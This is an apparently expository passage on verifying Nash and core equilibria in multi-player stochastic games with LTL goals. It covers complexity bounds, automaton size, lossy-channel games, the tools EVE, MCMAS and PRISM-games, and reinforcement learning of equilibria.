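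Gutierrez and colleagues also study whether a given deviation by a given coalition succeeds, a problem they call "beneficial deviation". For the deviation to succeed, all members must lose under the original profile. The algorithm then fixes the members' new strategies and treats all outsiders as one controller. The deviation fails if this controller can make at least one member's goal fail with positive probability. For instance, if the sender alone switches from always idling to always communicating, the deviation fails because the receiver can keep idling.

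### How hard the questions are

The class 2EXPTIME contains the problems that a computer can solve in time 2^(2^p), where p is a polynomial in the length of the input. A problem is complete for the class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. No algorithm can solve such a problem in exponential time for all inputs, which, unlike P ≠ NP, has been proven.

| Question, with LTL goals | Without chance | With chance |
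|---|---|---|
| E-Nash, A-Nash | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| E-Core, A-Core | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Is a given profile a Nash equilibrium? | in PSPACE | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Is a given profile in the core? | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Does a given coalition deviation succeed? | in PSPACE | 2EXPTIME-complete |

The right-hand column gives the theorems of Gutierrez and colleagues. The upper bound for E-Nash and A-Nash relies on the search that can miss equilibria, so it needs a new proof. The lower bounds do not depend on that search.

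The lower bounds already hold for games with a single player. Given any Markov decision process and LTL formula φ, we can add a new start state with two actions, one leading to a dead end and one into the process. The player's goal is to enter the process and satisfy φ from the next round on. Choosing the dead end is then a Nash equilibrium exactly if no strategy in the process satisfies φ almost surely. So checking an equilibrium is at least as hard as verifying LTL for Markov decision processes, which is 2EXPTIME-complete. Having more players and a solution concept adds little to the worst-case complexity, because trying all sets of winners and all coalitions adds only a single exponential factor.

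### Where the double exponential comes from

The main cost is the deterministic automaton, and an example shows how large it can get. Suppose a play shows a series of words, each made up of n bits and preceded by the label "start". Then the label "query" appears once, followed by one more word. Let the goal be that the queried word is one of the earlier words. In LTL:

F(start ∧ [X one ↔ F(query ∧ X one)] ∧ … ∧ [Xⁿ one ↔ F(query ∧ Xⁿ one)])

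Here Xⁿ stands for n copies of X. The formula is true when the bits after some "start" match the bits after "query" one by one, and its length grows only as n².

A deterministic automaton must record which n-bit words have appeared, because any of them may come up in the query. There are 2ⁿ such words, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets of them, and each set requires a separate state. With three bits there are 256 sets, and with five bits more than four billion.

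A nondeterministic automaton can guess which earlier word the query will repeat and remember only that word, so about 2ⁿ memory states are enough. Guessing works when the aim is to find one play that satisfies a formula, because the algorithm can choose the whole play and check the guess later. This makes a given deviation easier to check in games without chance. The outsiders need just one play that breaks a member's goal, and the algorithm can construct it step by step in polynomial space, storing only the current state. The same argument works for a single losing player looking for a better strategy against fixed opponents.

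When the game involves chance, the words and the query may be random. A player has to act before knowing the query, and a single strategy must work for nearly all queries, so guessing one future correctly is not enough.

The algorithm for solving the two-player games takes time polynomial in the number of states and exponential in the number of priorities. Because the number of priorities is only singly exponential, the total time stays within the doubly exponential bound.

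Goals given as priorities from the start avoid this extra computation. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* shows that, in the leader's version of the problem, verification with Nash equilibria is coNP-complete for parity goals, which means that a short counterexample can prove any "no" answer. Gutierrez and colleagues note that restricting LTL to simpler formulas can bring the one-player problem down to NP or EXPTIME, but two-player games remain 2EXPTIME-complete for several simple fragments, even without chance.

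The worst case may also be rare in practice. Adalat and colleagues report that existing tools build the automata for typical goals in milliseconds, because people seldom write deeply nested formulas.

### Queues that can grow without limit

The algorithms above assume finitely many states, but systems that communicate through queues of unlimited length have infinitely many. In the games that Stan and colleagues study, the players add messages to a queue and remove them, and in every round the queue loses each waiting message with a fixed probability λ. If λ = 0.1, all messages in a queue of twenty survive a round with probability 0.9^20, about 12%.

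The procedure for the core stays the same, but some of its steps become impossible to carry out. Stan and colleagues prove that E-Core and A-Core are undecidable when the players' goals and φ are arbitrary almost-sure LTL formulas. The proof needs only one player, whose goal is to visit one set of states infinitely often and eventually stay in another forever. Earlier work had shown that no algorithm can decide whether such a player can succeed.

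The questions become decidable if each player wants either to reach a set of states or to stay within a set of states forever. The property φ can then combine several "eventually" conditions, several "always" conditions, or several "infinitely often" conditions. Two consequences of message loss make the questions decidable.

First, a longer queue can turn into a shorter one by losing messages. If a player can reach a target with positive probability from the queue ab, the player can also do so from any longer queue that contains a and later b and ends in the same letter, because the extra messages might all disappear at once. An algorithm can therefore describe an infinite set of queues by a finite list of the shortest ones. A 1952 theorem of Graham Higman implies that this set can grow only finitely many times as the algorithm works backwards from the target, so the search ends.

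Second, long queues tend to shrink. The players add at most one message per round, while the queue loses a fraction λ of its messages on average. With λ = 0.1, a queue of more than ten messages shrinks on average. Whatever the players do, play almost surely keeps returning to a finite set of states, which lets Stan and colleagues reuse arguments for finite games.

Most of these algorithms have non-elementary worst-case running time, so no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds it. Replacing random message losses with arbitrary ones does not make the problem easier. If the communication line may lose messages arbitrarily, no algorithm can decide whether some infinite play avoids a given set of states, although one exists for the corresponding question with random losses.

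### What the tools can do

The Equilibrium Verification Environment, or EVE, handles the Nash questions for games without chance. Gutierrez and colleagues (2020) built it on the same idea of a product game and punishing regions. A user describes each component in a modelling language and gives the goals in LTL. EVE can check whether an equilibrium exists, test whether a formula holds in some or all equilibria, and output the strategies. It covers only pure strategies with finite memory, but this loses no generality in games without chance. Gutierrez and colleagues stress that replacing a system in EVE with one that behaves identically step by step does not change the equilibria.

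MCMAS, another verification tool, checks formulas of logics about strategic ability. One such logic, ATL*, has an operator ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ, which means that coalition C can enforce ψ whatever the others do. In a game without chance, φ holds in some core profile if and only if there is a set W for which two conditions are true:

- ⟨⟨all players⟩⟩ (φ and the goals of W)
- ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩ (the goals of C), for every coalition C outside W

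A logic of this kind can therefore express the core directly. Najib extends ATL* with guarantees about long-run average rewards, and checking a formula remains 2EXPTIME-complete if each guarantee concerns a single kind of reward. According to Gutierrez and colleagues, the verification tools EVE and MCMAS could not handle chance in 2021.

PRISM-games does handle chance. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems*, extended it to games with simultaneous moves, where players maximise a probability or an expected reward. The tool calculates exact results for a finite number of rounds. For unlimited play, it approximates the result by repeatedly updating estimates of what the players can achieve. The 2021 paper's description of the tool as limited to a finite number of rounds is therefore true only of its exact calculations.

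This kind of approximation cannot settle questions about almost-sure goals. In hide-or-run, the runner can guarantee any chance below 1 of getting home, but not a chance of exactly 1. The estimates would approach 1, just as they would if the runner could win almost surely, so they would not show that the runner is not a fulfilled coalition.

PRISM-games also leaves the choice of coalitions to the user. *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) allows any number of coalitions, but each query fixes their members. The tool then looks for an equilibrium among them that maximizes their total payoff and remains an equilibrium in every later state.

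How players are grouped into coalitions affects which outcomes are equilibria. In one example, three players have €10 each and can invest €0, €5 or €10 in a common fund, which doubles the money and divides it equally. If each player forms a separate coalition, the only equilibrium is that nobody invests and nobody gains anything. If all three invested €10, each would gain €10, but this is not an equilibrium because any one of them could gain €13.33 by investing nothing while the others still invest €10.

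A version of the core for these payoffs gives a different answer, because it considers all seven coalitions. The outcome where nobody invests is not in the core, since all three players can agree to invest. The outcome where everyone invests €10 is in the core, because the three together can never gain more than €30, two players on their own can guarantee at most €6.67 between them, and a single player can guarantee only €0. A user of PRISM-games would have to set up these comparisons one by one.

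### A fixed number of rounds

Deciding whether an equilibrium exists is hard when play is unlimited. If the game ends after a given number of rounds, one always exists, because working backwards from the last round produces a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Rajasekaran and Vardi therefore ask how hard it is to check whether a given profile is an equilibrium in such games. Each player maximises the probability of reaching one of certain states, and at most a fixed number of players act in each state, which keeps the transition table small.

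Checking whether a strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium has been found to be EXPTIME-complete, while checking whether it is subgame-perfect is in PSPACE. This is surprising because subgame perfection is the stricter condition.

Both problems are hard because the input gives the number of rounds in binary, so twenty digits can specify a game of a million rounds. For subgame perfection, an algorithm can avoid writing down the whole game. If a profile is not subgame perfect, then after some history a small change of strategy immediately raises one player's chance of success. The algorithm can guess that history and compare the player's chances with and without the change.

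Such a flaw may not matter for Nash equilibrium, as in the version of the door game where k also wants the door open. The algorithm instead has to compute a player's best complete strategy from the start, which it does round by round.

A bad equilibrium can still pass the stricter test. For example, the profile in which the sender and receiver both always idle is subgame-perfect, because after any history neither can deliver a missing block alone.

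### Learning strategies when the probabilities are unknown

All the algorithms so far take the game as input, including which moves are possible. Adalat and colleagues instead let the players learn by playing episodes of limited length. They turn each goal into a small automaton, run the automata alongside the game, and reward each player at the end of an episode according to whether its goal holds. A player's expected reward then equals the probability that its goal holds, so standard reinforcement learning can maximise it. The players gain more experience by replaying recorded episodes as if progress towards a goal had been different.

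Nash-Q learning provably converges to an equilibrium under certain conditions. It keeps a table of estimated payoffs and solves a small one-round game in every state. If that game has several equilibria, the method needs a rule for choosing one, and small errors in the estimates must not cause large jumps in the chosen payoffs. In experiments on eight game instances, Nash-Q finished only on Stag Hunt, a small repeated game, and ran out of time after 96 hours on all the others. Other learning methods could handle these games, but they have no general guarantee of reaching an equilibrium.

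To test whether a learned profile is stable, Adalat and colleagues freeze all players but one, let that player continue training, and record any improvement. They do this for each player and add up the improvements. In seven of the eight instances the total was at most 0.044, below their tolerance of 0.05. In the eighth, where players harvest apples and can zap one another, it was about 0.21. A low total does not prove that a profile is close to an equilibrium, since a longer search might find a better deviation.

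The guarantees on the probabilities are firmer. From 1,000 new episodes of a fixed profile, Adalat and colleagues can bound the true probability of a goal to within 0.043 with 95% confidence. Even if the goal holds in all 1,000 episodes, the bound shows only that its probability is at least 0.957. By the same formula, a margin of 0.001 takes about 1.8 million episodes. Establishing that a goal holds almost surely requires knowing which moves are possible, because no finite number of episodes can show it.
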